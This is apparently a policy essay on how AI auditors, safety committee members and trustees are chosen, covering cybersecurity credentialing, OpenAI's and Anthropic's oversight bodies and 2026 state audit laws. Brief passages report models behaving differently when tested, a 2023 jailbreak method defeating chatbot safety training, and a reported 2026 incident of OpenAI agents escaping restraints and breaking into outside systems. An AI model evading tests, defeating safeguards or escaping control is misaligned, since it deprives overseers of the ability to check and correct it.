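The Department of Homeland Security had asked the National Research Council, which advises the American government, whether cybersecurity should become a profession. A committee of eight held three workshops and published its answer in the National Research Council's *Professionalizing the Nation's Cybersecurity Workforce* (2013). It recommended that governments and others professionalise an occupation only when three conditions hold:

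1. The occupation is well defined. It has a stable body of knowledge, clear boundaries, career paths tied to the credentials, and agreed ethical standards. It needn't have all of these, but it is readier with more of them.
2. There is credible evidence that something is wrong with the workforce, such as poor skills or a lack of accountability, and a convincing argument that the proposed credential would fix it.
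3. The benefits outweigh the costs.

The second condition is easy to overlook. For example, if AI auditors write weak reports because companies withhold documents, an exam for auditors won't help.

The committee judged that cybersecurity as a whole wasn't ready because it was too broad to count as one occupation, its technologies and threats were changing too fast, and employers already couldn't find enough people. Licensing seemed especially premature. A licensed engineer can say with some certainty that a bridge will stand, but nobody knew enough to say the same of software, which also has to withstand people trying to break it. Both problems apply to frontier AI, where the model itself may behave differently when it detects a test.

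Employers also risked putting too much trust in certificates. The committee noted that some of the most capable people in the field were self-taught hackers, whom a strict certificate requirement would exclude. Employers with no security specialists of their own value certificates most, and are presumably the least likely to notice when a certificate holder lacks the necessary skill.

The committee distinguished two ways a credential can entrench outdated knowledge. In what it called obsolescence, the examination is already out of date by the time experts agree on it. In ossification, people who have passed stop learning because nothing rewards them for knowing more than the examination covered. Updating the questions solves obsolescence, but preventing ossification also requires continuing education and periodic retesting. The committee suggested testing fundamental concepts where possible,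 since they change slowly, but a candidate can understand the fundamentals and still lack the skills the job currently requires.

The committee found a compelling case for certification in only one speciality, digital forensics, which recovers evidence from computers for use in court. The work is narrow, and the law already defines much of the procedure. Even so, one federal agency wanted all its examiners certified so that courts would believe them, while another discouraged certification because a lawyer could use one failed exam to discredit a capable witness.

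AI auditing may have a few similarly narrow tasks, such as confirming that the model a company released is the one it tested. Examiners could write a procedure for that now, even if wider rules for AI auditors would be premature.

The National Research Council report is better on the trade-offs than on the evidence. Its committee relied mainly on what speakers told it, and it heard "almost every imaginable point of view." The Department of Homeland Security had also asked about performance-based tests, but the committee left them out because nobody raised them at the workshops.

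### Britain's chartered titles

Others wanted to move faster. In 2014, *Professionalizing Cybersecurity*, by Spidalieri and Kern, set out a path to universal standards for the field. Britain has since gone further towards such standards than the United States. Its government backed the UK Cyber Security Council, which received a royal charter in 2022 and awards titles up to "chartered", which British engineers and accountants also use. Applicants choose a speciality, such as security testing or audit, submit an account of their work, and answer assessors' questions about it.

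Ministers argued that employers couldn't compare the many competing qualifications and that newcomers couldn't tell which ones led to a career. ITPro's *Why does cybersecurity still struggle with professionalization?* similarly criticizes fragmented certificates and pathways. It contrasts them with the older title of Chartered IT Professional, whose holders need a supporter, an assessor's approval and continuous training.

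The British and American positions conflict less than they seem to. The American committee worried most about requirements that would shut good people out, and the British titles are not required for most jobs. A chartered title also depends less on a fixed syllabus, because assessors can ask about recent work. The assessors still have to agree on what counts as good work, which reviewers of ethics consultants' portfolios found difficult.

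A government can make a voluntary title compulsory in practice by requiring it in its own contracts. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has begun to do this for people who lead tests of government systems. A buyer can do the same for AI audits without a new law, and can drop the requirement quickly if it excludes good auditors.

### Do certified staff do better work?

There is little evidence that certificate holders do better work. Certifying bodies publish surveys showing that holders earn more, or that managers value them, but if employers demand a certificate, its holders will earn more whether or not they do better work. Some practitioners at the American committee's workshops said certificates had helped their careers, but a few left them off their CVs because some employers thought less of people who listed them.

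The Defense Department could have produced much better evidence. Its 2005 rule gave existing staff up to four years to pass, so some units must have finished long before others. Researchers could have checked whether the department's "red teams", groups that attack its systems to expose weaknesses, found it harder to break into a unit once its staff were certified, compared with units still waiting. No such study seems to have been published. The comparison would have been less clean than the one between Italian towns, because well-run units might have certified their people first. A government that introduces a certificate for AI auditors could choose at random who must take it first, and have a second team recheck everyone's audits.

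### Target passed its assessment

In September 2013, the American retailer Target passed an assessment against the card industry's security standard. About two months later, attackers began stealing some 40 million card numbers from its shops. They got in with a password taken from a refrigeration contractor and installed software on the cash registers that copied each card. Target's monitoring system raised an alarm on the Saturday after Thanksgiving, but nobody acted on it in time.

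Consultants from Verizon then tested the network. According to the journalist Brian Krebs, who obtained their report, nothing stopped them from reaching the registers once they were inside, and they reached one through a deli scale. They also cracked 86% of the staff passwords they tried.

The assessor may have been competent. The standard concentrates on systems that handle card data, so even an excellent assessor could have followed it without looking at the separate system that the contractor's password belonged to. She could also have confirmed that Target had a monitoring system without learning whether its staff would respond on a holiday weekend. But if the registers were already exposed in September and the standard required a check that would have revealed it, a good assessor should have objected. Two banks sued the firm they believed had done the assessment but soon dropped the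 case, so no court examined its work.

When an audit misses a fault, the auditor may have been poor or the scope too narrow. An investigator could tell which by having two skilled teams repeat the audit, one under the original rules and one free to look anywhere. If the first team finds the fault, the original auditor was probably poor. If only the second team finds it, the scope was too narrow, and hiring auditors with better credentials would not have helped.

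AI audits can fail in the same way. Suppose a company hires an auditor to check whether it followed its own safety policy, and the policy doesn't mention that staff can switch off the monitoring. She may do the job perfectly and still miss the main danger, but she can at least say in her report what she wasn't asked to check. An exam could test for this by giving candidates an audit with a poorly chosen scope and seeing who objects.

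### Should investors know which directors understand security?

After breaches at Target and other companies, investors wanted to know whether boards understood cybersecurity. In March 2022, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, proposed that listed companies disclose whether any director had cybersecurity expertise and, if so, what kind.

The SEC's proposal didn't define cybersecurity expertise. JD Supra's *Proposed SEC Cybersecurity Rules* lists work experience among the criteria a company would consider, and a degree or certificate could also count. WilmerHale's *SEC Proposes New Public Company Cybersecurity Disclosure Rules* (2022) contrasts this with the existing rule on financial experts, which sets fixed criteria. One company could therefore have named a former head of security as its expert, while another named a director who had passed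 a multiple-choice exam, and investors would have had to read the details to tell them apart.

Supporters thought investors needed the information to judge whether a board could question management. Opponents replied that companies would feel obliged to appoint a specialist, that too few were available, and that directors oversee many technical risks without being experts in them. Commissioner Hester Peirce objected that the wider proposal read like a list of expectations about how companies should run their security.

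The SEC adopted the final rules in July 2023 by three votes to two, without the item on directors' expertise, as Cooley's *SEC Adopts Comprehensive Cybersecurity Disclosure Requirements* reports. The SEC said it was persuaded that managers mostly design and run security, and that directors with broad skills in risk and strategy "often effectively oversee management's efforts" without specialist knowledge, according to IR Magazine's *SEC adopts cyber-security rules without director expertise element*. Companies still have to describe their managers' relevant expertise. Caroline Crenshaw, an SEC commissioner, called this an important first step and said that commenters of all kinds agreed such expertise was critical.

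The commission was probably right that a vague disclosure would have done more to increase the number of certificates than to improve understanding. Its argument about generalists is weaker, because the commission said "often" without explaining how a board can tell whether it is an exception. A generalist director who doubts what managers tell her can also call in an outside security firm, but in frontier AI she would have far fewer firms to call.

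### Proof that anyone can check

Hackers developed a way to show their skill without an examiner. When a researcher reports a flaw in a product, the maker can confirm it, fix it and credit her by name. Since 1999, a public catalogue called CVE has given such flaws standard numbers, so an employer can look up what a candidate says she found. Many companies also run bug bounties, which pay outsiders for valid reports. At competitions such as Pwn2Own, contestants have to break into an up-to-date phone or browser in front of judges within a time limit.

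This is a track record in the strict sense, because each attack either succeeds or fails. It is also open to the self-taught people whom the American committee feared certificates would exclude.

But a public record lists successes without the number of attempts they took. Suppose one researcher has found 12 flaws after examining 400 products, and another has found 6 after examining 10. The first has the longer list, but an employer who needs one particular product examined should prefer the second, if the products were equally hard to find flaws in.

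It is even harder to judge a person's ability from a blank record. When the Defense Department ran its first bug bounty in 2016, more than 1,400 people registered and it accepted 138 reports, so at least 90% of the registrants had nothing accepted. Many may never have tried, and others may have found flaws that someone else had already reported. People can also have few reports to show because their employers require secrecy, which limits publications too, or because they have little free time.

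A bug bounty hunter also does only part of an auditor's job. She can stop after finding one serious flaw, while an auditor has to say how thorough the search was and what flaws might remain.

### What AI auditors could prove in public

An equivalent for AI would be a public catalogue of confirmed faults in safety tests and safeguards. Each entry would name the model version, who found the fault and who confirmed it. Rerunning a test can settle many claims that it is faulty, but a claim that a model is hiding its real goals would be much harder to confirm, so the catalogue would favour people who work on faults that are easier to confirm.

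Security researchers can often attack a copy of a program on their own computers, but the most capable AI models mostly run on their developers' machines. A company can close the account of anyone who probes its safeguards, so researchers would need a promise that it won't punish honest testing. They would also need access to old versions, since nobody can confirm a fault in a model that the company has withdrawn.

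Some findings would be too dangerous to publish, such as a reliable way to make a model explain how to grow a virus. In cybersecurity, researchers usually publish the details of a flaw only after the maker has fixed it. For the worst AI flaws, a trusted laboratory could check the finding in private and publish only the finder's name and the flaw's severity.

A competition would solve the problem of uncounted attempts, because organisers could give every contestant the same planted-fault test and failures would be as visible as successes.

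Contestants would probably use AI tools, as they would at work. In 2025 the company XBOW's automated system topped the American rankings on HackerOne, a large bug-bounty site, so a long list of findings may now show mainly that someone has good software. Organisers could run the same tools without a human and compare the results. If the software alone finds 14 of 20 planted faults and a contestant using it finds 15, she has added only one fault, but she has contributed much more if she also rejects eight of the software's false alarms.

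## How AI companies choose safety board members and trustees

OpenAI and Anthropic have chosen the people who oversee their safety decisions based on career and reputation, not certificates or tests. OpenAI has put two AI safety researchers on its safety committee. Anthropic most recently chose a former central banker and an astrophysicist for the trust that elects most of its board.

### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

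OpenAI created its Safety and Security Committee in May 2024 to make recommendations to the full board (OpenAI, 2024). Its first members included Sam Altman, the chief executive, whose decisions the committee would review. He left that September, when the committee gained the power to delay a release. Since OpenAI restructured in October 2025, the committee has belonged to the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company. Delaware's attorney general, who reviewed the restructuring, said the committee can halt a release even if the model meets OpenAI's own risk limits.

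The chair, Zico Kolter, led Carnegie Mellon University's machine learning department when he joined the board in 2024, and OpenAI cited his research on AI safety and robustness. In 2023, he and three colleagues published an automated method for writing strings of text that made several companies' chatbots ignore their safety training. This research is unusually relevant to the role because an overseer also has to find faults in other people's safeguards.

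Kolter's record as chair is much harder to judge. In 2026 OpenAI's AI agents escaped their restraints and broke into outside computer systems without its researchers' knowledge. *OpenAI adds a prominent AI doomer to its board of directors* (2026), a TechCrunch article republished by Ammon News, reported that Kolter had not commented publicly on these incidents. Outsiders can't tell whether the committee objected in private, missed the danger or never heard about it.

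Paul Christiano joined the committee on 9 September 2026. From 2017 to 2021 he led OpenAI's alignment research, which aims to make AI systems do what people intend. He then founded the Alignment Research Center. The OpenAI Foundation said its governance was stronger with people "prepared to challenge prevailing assumptions".

Christiano (2026) gave his own reasons in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*. He thinks AI may soon automate AI research, which could make models far more capable within months. Developers also train AI agents to get as much reward as they can, which he thinks could lead the agents to undermine human control. He wrote that the industry, including OpenAI, is not on track to reduce this risk to an acceptable level, but that OpenAI could reduce it significantly if it "rises to the occasion".

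He put the risk at 4% over the next year and 15% over three years. These figures imply that the risk rises to about 6% in each of the second and third years if nothing has gone wrong before then. He stressed that his estimates were not based on a precise model.

Christiano also wrote that his joining was not an endorsement, and that the world should judge AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results". This standard is sensible because a company that appoints a well-known critic immediately looks more credible, whether or not it later takes the critic's advice.

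Christiano and Kolter are both non-voting observers on the company's own board, according to Longterm Wiki's *OpenAI Foundation*. Their power comes from the committee, so it depends on the Foundation keeping its authority over safety. A commentator interviewed by Fortune (2026) said that if the structure made it harder to sell shares to the public, he wouldn't be surprised if OpenAI asked the attorneys general to change the 2025 agreement.

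### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes an independent body of five trustees with no financial interest in the company. The trust holds a special class of shares that lets it elect directors. At first it could elect one of five, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023). It can now elect four of seven.

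Accounts differ on whether the trust can also stop a decision directly. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a translated Wall Street Journal article, reports that the trust can block important decisions. Anthropic's description mentions only a right to notice of certain actions. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) suggests that the notice gives the trust time to act through the directors it elects. The trust's governing agreement was still unpublished in early October, so outsiders couldn't check these accounts against it.

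One of the trust's four board seats had also been empty since May, leaving three directors elected by the trust and three by shareholders. The chief executive, Dario Amodei, breaks ties, so the trust's directors could not outvote the others until someone filled the seat.

Anthropic says that a large enough majority of its shareholders can change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* argued that, given such provisions, the company had not shown that the trust could do anything its shareholders disliked. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in October to sell shares to the public, the founders will hold 50.1% of the votes on general matters after the sale, though they can't use these votes to elect the trust's directors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the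 founders and employees together could overrule the trust.

### What Anthropic looks for in a trustee

Anthropic's board chose the first trustees after a year of searching and interviews. It looked for thoughtful people of strong character who deeply understood AI's risks, benefits and likely course. Christiano was one of the five, along with the heads of the RAND Corporation and three organisations concerned with global health, poverty or charity. Two rival companies picked the same researcher, which is consistent with a small field in which a few people have most of the standing.

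Anthropic's existing trustees now choose new ones in consultation with the company. In July 2026 they appointed Ben Bernanke, who chaired the Federal Reserve from 2006 to 2014 and shared the 2022 Nobel prize in economics. According to Anthropic, Neil Buddy Shah, who chairs the trust, said Bernanke had guided the country through the financial crisis with "expertise, independence, and sound judgment" and that this was the standard he looked for.

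Bernanke's record before the crisis is less impressive. In March 2007 he told Congress that the damage from risky mortgages "seems likely to be contained". He was a leading scholar of banking panics, with a large staff and access to confidential bank data, but he did not foresee the worst one in decades. His record is better evidence that he can act under pressure than that he can recognise a new danger early.

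In October the trust added Chris Stubbs, a Harvard physicist who helped discover that the universe's expansion is speeding up. Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, praised him for following evidence "even when it went against the prevailing wisdom of the field" (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*). Shah cited his experience leading large scientific projects. Both qualities are relevant to oversight, and readers can check the first in published work.

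The registration statement describes the trustees as people with expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. None of the four current trustees is known for AI safety research, and the fifth seat is vacant. The directors the trust has elected have similar backgrounds. Reed Hastings ran Netflix, Vas Narasimhan runs the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell was chief financial officer of Microsoft and General Motors. Mowshowitz calls the trust "a good governance body, not an AI safety body".

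Even if the trustees mainly choose directors and don't review models themselves, they still have to identify people who can judge AI risk, which is the same novice's problem that any appointing board has. A trust without a safety researcher needs advice to do this, and the easiest place to get it is Anthropic.

### The members compared

| Member | Field | AI safety research | Institutions run | Disclosed ties |
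|---|---|---|---|---|
| **OpenAI's committee** | | | | |
| Zico Kolter | Machine learning | Robustness; attacks on safeguards | University department | Co-founded Gray Swan, an AI security firm |
| Paul Christiano | AI alignment | Alignment; training from human feedback | Alignment Research Center | Former OpenAI employee and Anthropic trustee; government adviser |
| Adam D'Angelo | Software | None known | Quora | Quora sells access to AI models, including OpenAI's |
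| Paul Nakasone | Cybersecurity | None known | National Security Agency | On the company's board |
| Nicole Seligman | Law | None known | Sony's American business | On the company's board |
| **Anthropic's trust** | | | | |
| Neil Buddy Shah | Global health | None known | Clinton Health Access Initiative | Trustee since 2023 |
| Richard Fontaine | National security | None known | Center for a New American Security | Former member of a Pentagon advisory board |
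| Ben Bernanke | Economics | None known | Federal Reserve | Will advise on Anthropic's economic research |
| Chris Stubbs | Astrophysics | None known; has written on AI and reproducible science | Harvard's science division | Helped Harvard get access to Claude |

(D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman are listed as of the October 2025 restructuring. D'Angelo was then on the company's board too.)

OpenAI's committee includes both kinds of member, while Anthropic's trust has only one kind. The trust's financial rule is stricter, since trustees hold no Anthropic shares and are paid only for their time.

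Trustees can have other ties, however. As a Harvard adviser, Stubbs helped the university get access to several companies' models, including Anthropic's Claude, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Former Harvard AI Adviser Joins Anthropic Oversight Trust Weeks After Stepping Down* (2026). He left that role less than three weeks before joining the trust. His successor at Harvard had spent the previous year on leave working with Anthropic. Stubbs probably joined the trust with a good opinion of Anthropic's product, though none of this suggests that he will go easy on the company.

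### Google, Meta, Microsoft and xAI

As of 2025, the other large developers relied mostly on their own staff. At Google DeepMind, chief operating officer Lila Ibrahim co-chaired the Responsibility and Safety Council, and co-founder Shane Legg led a separate council on advanced AI. Ibrahim and Legg knew the models well, but they worked for the company whose releases they reviewed.

In March 2019, Google named eight outsiders to an advisory council on AI, including a former diplomat and the president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. More than 2,000 employees signed a petition against the think tank's president, and Google dissolved the council about a week after announcing it.

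Microsoft had an internal committee of researchers and engineers and shared a Deployment Safety Board with OpenAI. In 2024 Microsoft confirmed that it had tested an early version of GPT-4 on some users without that board's review. Meta's Oversight Board has prominent outside members, such as a former prime minister of Denmark, but it rules on Facebook and Instagram posts and has no say over which AI models Meta releases. xAI, now part of SpaceX, took advice from the safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, who could make recommendations but could not block decisions.

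Google, Meta and SpaceX have since signed the White House accord, which covers board oversight, so they may soon have to decide what kind of outsider they want.

### Specialists and generalists

Management chooses what to show the board, and the case for specialists is that they can notice what is missing. Suppose management reports that a model failed to help novices with a dangerous experiment. Someone who has run such tests will ask how long the novices had and whether the model's safeguards were on. A generalist may not know to ask these questions, and won't learn to from a confident presentation.

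The case for generalists is that directors must act on problems as well as spot them. A director may have to tell a popular chief executive to delay a launch worth billions, then hold to that decision for weeks while investors, colleagues and perhaps officials call her. Someone who has run a central bank or a spy agency has experience resisting this kind of pressure, which many researchers lack.

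Managers misled the boards of both Enron and Theranos, which suggests that neither subject expertise nor senior government or military experience is enough for good oversight. The chair of Enron's audit committee, Robert Jaedicke, was an accounting professor and a former dean of Stanford's business school. Theranos, a blood-testing company, had two former secretaries of state and several retired military officers on its board, but hardly anyone who knew about laboratory tests.

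### What studies of other boards found

After Enron collapsed, Congress made listed companies disclose whether their audit committee had a "financial expert" and, if not, why not. The Securities and Exchange Commission first proposed to count mainly people with accounting experience, then widened the definition to include, for example, executives who had supervised accountants. (Its later proposal on directors' cybersecurity expertise had no definition at all.)

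DeFond, Hann and Hu (2005) tested whether the narrower definition would have been better. They looked at share prices over the three days around 702 appointments of outside directors to audit committees. Prices rose, on average, when the new member was an accounting expert, but not when she had another kind of financial expertise. The rise was concentrated in companies that already had strong governance.

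This supports appointing specialists whose skill closely matches the task, and it suggests that they need a board that will listen. But share prices reflect what investors expected, not whether the accounts improved. Investors also care about their own returns, so the same test would be of little use for judging a director whose job is to protect the public from a company's products.

Agrawal and Chadha (2005) compared 159 American companies that had to correct their published earnings with 159 similar companies that did not. Companies with an independent financial expert on the board or audit committee were less likely to have issued a correction. The share of independent directors made no clear difference. Corrections were more common where the chief executive came from the founding family. Selection could explain part of the experts' apparent benefit, as with board-certified doctors. Still,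 the finding is a reason to be wary of giving up competence to get a board with no ties to the company.

Banks provide evidence on risk-taking, which is closer to the problem in AI. Minton, Taillard and Williamson (2014) found that American banks with more financial experts among their independent directors took more risk before the 2007–08 crisis. These banks did slightly better than other banks before the crisis and much worse during it. The result did not seem to come from powerful chief executives picking experts who would agree with them.

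Hau and Thum (2009) found nearly the opposite in Germany. They examined the careers of 593 supervisory board members at the 29 largest banks. Banks whose boards had less experience in finance lost more in the financial crisis. Many of the inexperienced members sat on the boards of state-owned banks, where politicians often hold seats. State-owned banks differ from private ones in other ways that could also explain the losses, and 29 banks is a small sample.

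Both results could be true. An expert who wants higher returns can see how to take more risk, while a politician may not notice the risks a bank is taking. If so, expertise makes directors better at pursuing whatever goal they have. An AI company could appoint a machine-learning expert who mostly wants to see the next model, and she would be more like the American bank directors than like Christiano. Boards therefore have to consider a specialist's goals as well as her expertise.

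None of these studies measured whether a director resisted pressure, though the main argument for generalists is that they do. Nobody can repeat the studies on AI companies yet, because the sample would be only nine overseers at two companies.

### What OpenAI's board could not do in 2023

The best-known test of an AI board's authority supports the generalists' side, though it is a single case. In November 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors used their legal power to dismiss Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with them. The four included Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Helen Toner, who studied AI policy.

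The directors gave the public and the staff almost no details. More than 700 of roughly 770 employees, including Sutskever, signed a letter threatening to leave. Altman returned within five days. Toner, Sutskever and a third director, Tasha McCauley, lost their seats, and only D'Angelo stayed on.

Someone used to running large institutions would probably have prepared a public explanation, spoken to senior staff and investors first, and chosen a replacement whom employees would accept. Even that might not have been enough, because many employees were about to sell shares whose value depended on the company staying intact. The directors' knowledge of AI did not help them with any of this. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* draws a lesson for Anthropic, that formal power inside an AI company may not match actual power.

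### Depending on the company for information

Toner said in 2024 that the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter, and that Altman had given directors inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. If she is right, even an excellent specialist on the board would have relied on inaccurate information, and could not have used their expertise to ask better questions about ChatGPT before it launched.

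Employees are the obvious second source of information. Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote to the Safety and Security Committee in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a week after OpenAI fired them from its safety and alignment teams. They said the firings had made former colleagues afraid to raise concerns or work with outside experts. Two of them had been involved in investigating a security incident. They were describing their own dismissal, and OpenAI may have had good reasons for it. But the committee has to find out whether staff are now afraid, and it can't do that by asking the managers who carried out the firings.

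One remedy is an internal audit team that reports to the board instead of to management. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) describes a team led by a chief audit executive, who proposes which risks to examine. The board approves the plan, and the team gets access to incident records, test results and staff. Most large listed companies already have such a team for other risks.

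An internal audit team could help generalist directors most with the parts of the job that change slowly. Gomez and colleagues expect findings about a model's behaviour to go out of date quickly and to require scarce specialists. Checks on who can override a safety decision, or whether warnings reach the board, would stay valid for longer and mostly need ordinary audit skills. Because an internal auditor is still an employee, the board would have to control her pay and dismissal. Gomez and colleagues suggest combining in-house staff with outside specialists, which would also give directors someone to call if the two disagreed.

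### Depending on the company for a seat

An overseer who wants to keep her post has a reason not to annoy the people who decide whether she stays. Anthropic's trustees serve one-year terms and elect their successors, so management can't dismiss them directly, but it has some say in choosing new ones. A trustee who causes trouble also needs her colleagues' support again within a year if she wants to stay.

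A trustee's next job may affect their independence more than their present one. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice, joined Anthropic's trust in January 2026 and left in August to become the company's first global affairs officer. Nobody has shown that the prospect of a job there affected his work as a trustee. But banning trustees from owning shares does little to keep them independent if they can move straight to a senior post at the company. American law bars an accounting firm from auditing a company if the company's finance chief worked on its audit for that firm within the previous year. The trust could set a similar waiting period before its members can take jobs at Anthropic.

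Defenders of these appointments can argue that famous people don't need the seat. Bernanke's reputation and income do not depend on Anthropic, and Christiano said publicly, before attending a meeting, that OpenAI was not on track. If either resigned in protest, the company would suffer more than he would. This gives them influence, but mostly in large, visible disputes. A member can resign only once, and few people would resign over a test that ran for ten minutes instead of an hour.

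Longer terms that can't be renewed would help with smaller disputes, because a trustee with four years left could keep objecting without jeopardizing a reappointment. Companies could also publish each objection after a delay, with security details removed, and record what management did about it. Outsiders could then judge a member's track record when that member was considered for a similar post.

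## How laws and standards decide who may audit AI

OpenAI and Anthropic could choose their board members and trustees however they liked. Companies will have a little less freedom in choosing auditors, because California and Illinois passed three laws in 2026 on who may audit AI. None of the laws requires auditors to pass an exam, though California's officials could add that requirement later.

| | California SB 813 | California AB 1405 | Illinois SB 315 |
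|---|---|---|---|
| Must anyone hire an auditor? | No | No | Yes, large frontier developers must do so every year |
| Main date | State criteria due by 1 January 2028 | Registry, and a ban on unregistered audits, from 1 January 2029 | Audits begin on 1 January 2028 |
| What an auditor must show | Whatever the state's criteria require | No skill in order to register, but each audit team must be competent | "Demonstrated competence" |
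| Who checks this before the audit | A state agency | Nobody | The company that hires the auditor |

### California's designated auditors

SB 813 creates the title "independent verification organisation" (IVO) for auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risk. The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), lets the state's Government Operations Agency decide what counts as proof of that expertise.

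An applicant must submit its qualifications, the benchmarks and methods it plans to use, and documents that let the agency check its claims. The agency must consider whether the applicant can assess an AI system's risks, manages its conflicts of interest, is independent of the companies it assesses, and has staff or contractors with "sufficient technical expertise". That phrase could mean a doctorate in machine learning, five completed audits, or a good score on a test with planted faults. The agency only has to "consider" these points, so it seems free to designate an applicant that is weak on one of them.

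The law lets an IVO take payment from the company it assesses, at reasonable market rates, as long as the fee doesn't depend on the findings. This bars a company from openly paying for a favorable finding, but a company that dislikes one IVO's report can still hire a different IVO the next year. In Gujarat, auditors skewed their readings in the plants' favor when the plants chose and paid them.

The agency must also write procedures for suspending an IVO or ending its designation for misrepresentation, conflicts of interest, poor record-keeping, failure to follow appropriate standards, lapses in cybersecurity, or conduct that casts doubt on its integrity, objectivity or competence. Cybersecurity matters because an auditor may hold secrets that a thief could use to attack the developer. Most of the other grounds can be acted on only after someone discovers the problem. Each IVO must report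 every year on its methods and on changes in its funding and governance, but the law doesn't require anyone to repeat a sample of its audits, so an IVO that writes tidy reports but misses dangerous faults could keep its designation for years.

Before it settles the criteria, the agency must consult working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. The engineers know the models best, and including rivals should stop any one company from getting criteria that suit its favourite auditor. However, the companies may all prefer an easy standard.

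The framework is voluntary, according to *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks* from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, so no company has to hire an IVO. A company might still want an audit in case someone sues it over harm from its AI, because a court can treat an audit that followed a recognised standard as relevant but not conclusive evidence.

### A registry without a test

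Under AB 1405, nobody in California may offer, sell or carry out a "covered AI audit" from 2029 without registering. The term means an audit of the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. A test of whether a model can help someone make a weapon may fall outside that definition, so some of the most important work on frontier models might not require registration.

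Registration doesn't test competence. According to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), an auditor pays a fee and supplies:

- its business name and contact details
- the California laws under which it does audits
- any relevant certificates or accreditations it holds
- a description of itself and its services, in up to 500 words
- its standard procedure, with the standards it applies and the basis for any claims that its methods are accurate

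An auditor with no certificates can leave that item blank. The agency then issues a number and publishes the information, stating that registration is not an endorsement. According to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026), the governor's office said the law sets standards for auditors' independence, transparency and integrity. The standards it listed don't include competence. Registration has the legal force of a licence, since unregistered auditors can't work, but it doesn't require the proof of skill that a licence normally does.

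Registered auditors must ensure that the people on each audit "collectively possess the knowledge, skills, and abilities necessary" for it. But the agency will usually learn about an incompetent team only if someone reports it, and the client may be unable to tell, or may be happy with a lenient report. The auditor's own employees are probably the most likely to notice, and the law protects them if they report misconduct. The agency can then remove the auditor from the registry, after giving it a chance to contest the decision or fix the problem. The agency can also adopt further standards of competence, so it could later add a test for registration.

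The law treats licensed accountants differently. It counts them as meeting its independence and competence rules if they follow their own profession's rules, and the state's accountancy board investigates complaints against them. The profession's code requires competence, but the board's experience is with accountants, and it may struggle to judge whether an accountant tested a model's safeguards properly.

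The limits on auditors joining companies they audit became weaker as the bill moved through the legislature. The first version, described in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 1405* (2025), would have barred an auditor from taking such a job for 12 months after the audit. The final law only bars individuals from seeking or accepting one while working on the audit, so an auditor could start negotiating the day after she signs her report. The law is stricter about people moving from the company to the auditor. Someone who had material responsibility for a system at the company can't join an audit of it for 12 months after leaving.

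### "My next-door neighbor"

Illinois, unlike California, makes companies hire an auditor. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) explains that SB 315 applies to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations. Each year the auditor must check whether the company has complied with the law, which includes following its own published plan for managing catastrophic risk. A company that doesn't get the audit can face a penalty of up to $1 million the first time and up to $3 million after that.

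An early version of the bill didn't make clear who could do the audits. At a hearing in May, John Curran, the Republican leader in the state senate, said he saw nothing "that would prohibit my next-door neighbor from being a third-party auditor", according to CNHI's *Illinois bill regulating powerful AI models advances*. The sponsor amended the bill the following week. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) shows that Curran later became one of the bill's chief co-sponsors and that the House passed it 110 to 0.

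The amended text of the Illinois General Assembly's *SB0315* requires "demonstrated competence to perform the audit", including experience of employing or contracting with people with technical expertise in the safety of frontier models. Neither the auditor nor the company may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. Curran's neighbour could probably register in California, but he would now probably not qualify in Illinois unless he runs a firm that has hired such experts.

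No Illinois official approves auditors in advance. The company picks a firm, and the attorney general could presumably argue later that an unqualified firm's work didn't count as an audit. The audit report would provide some evidence, because it must list the people who worked on the audit, disclose their conflicts of interest, describe their methods and carry the lead auditor's signature. Brundage and colleagues cite research on financial audits in which requiring the lead auditor's signature improved results.

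After the amendment, TechNet, a trade group for technology companies, still objected that auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards or certifications to guide them. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) predicts a different problem, a shortage of candidates who combine AI safety expertise, audit experience and independence. The firm suggests that developers start looking now and consider cybersecurity auditors, who might learn enough about frontier models by 2028.

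Even a well-qualified auditor may find the work hard to document. The company must show her everything she reasonably needs, but it can make her read the material on its premises and forbid her to take notes or copies. These limits protect trade secrets and keep dangerous details from spreading. They would also make it hard for a second team to check her work from her files.

### Licences under study

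Virginia and Congress are considering licensing AI auditors. Virginia's HB 797 directed a state commission to study how to do this and to recommend legislation, which the Transparency Coalition expects in early 2027, according to its *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*.

In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan published a draft of the Great American AI Act. Under the draft, a federal centre would license independent verification organisations (IVOs), set their qualifications and discipline them, and large developers would have to hire one twice a year. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026) describes this draft alongside proposals from Anthropic, which wants the government to explore licensing evaluators and to pay them from public or pooled funds. Illinois would accept compliance with an equivalent federal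 law in place of its own, so a federal licence could eventually replace the state's "demonstrated competence" standard.

### Is it too early?

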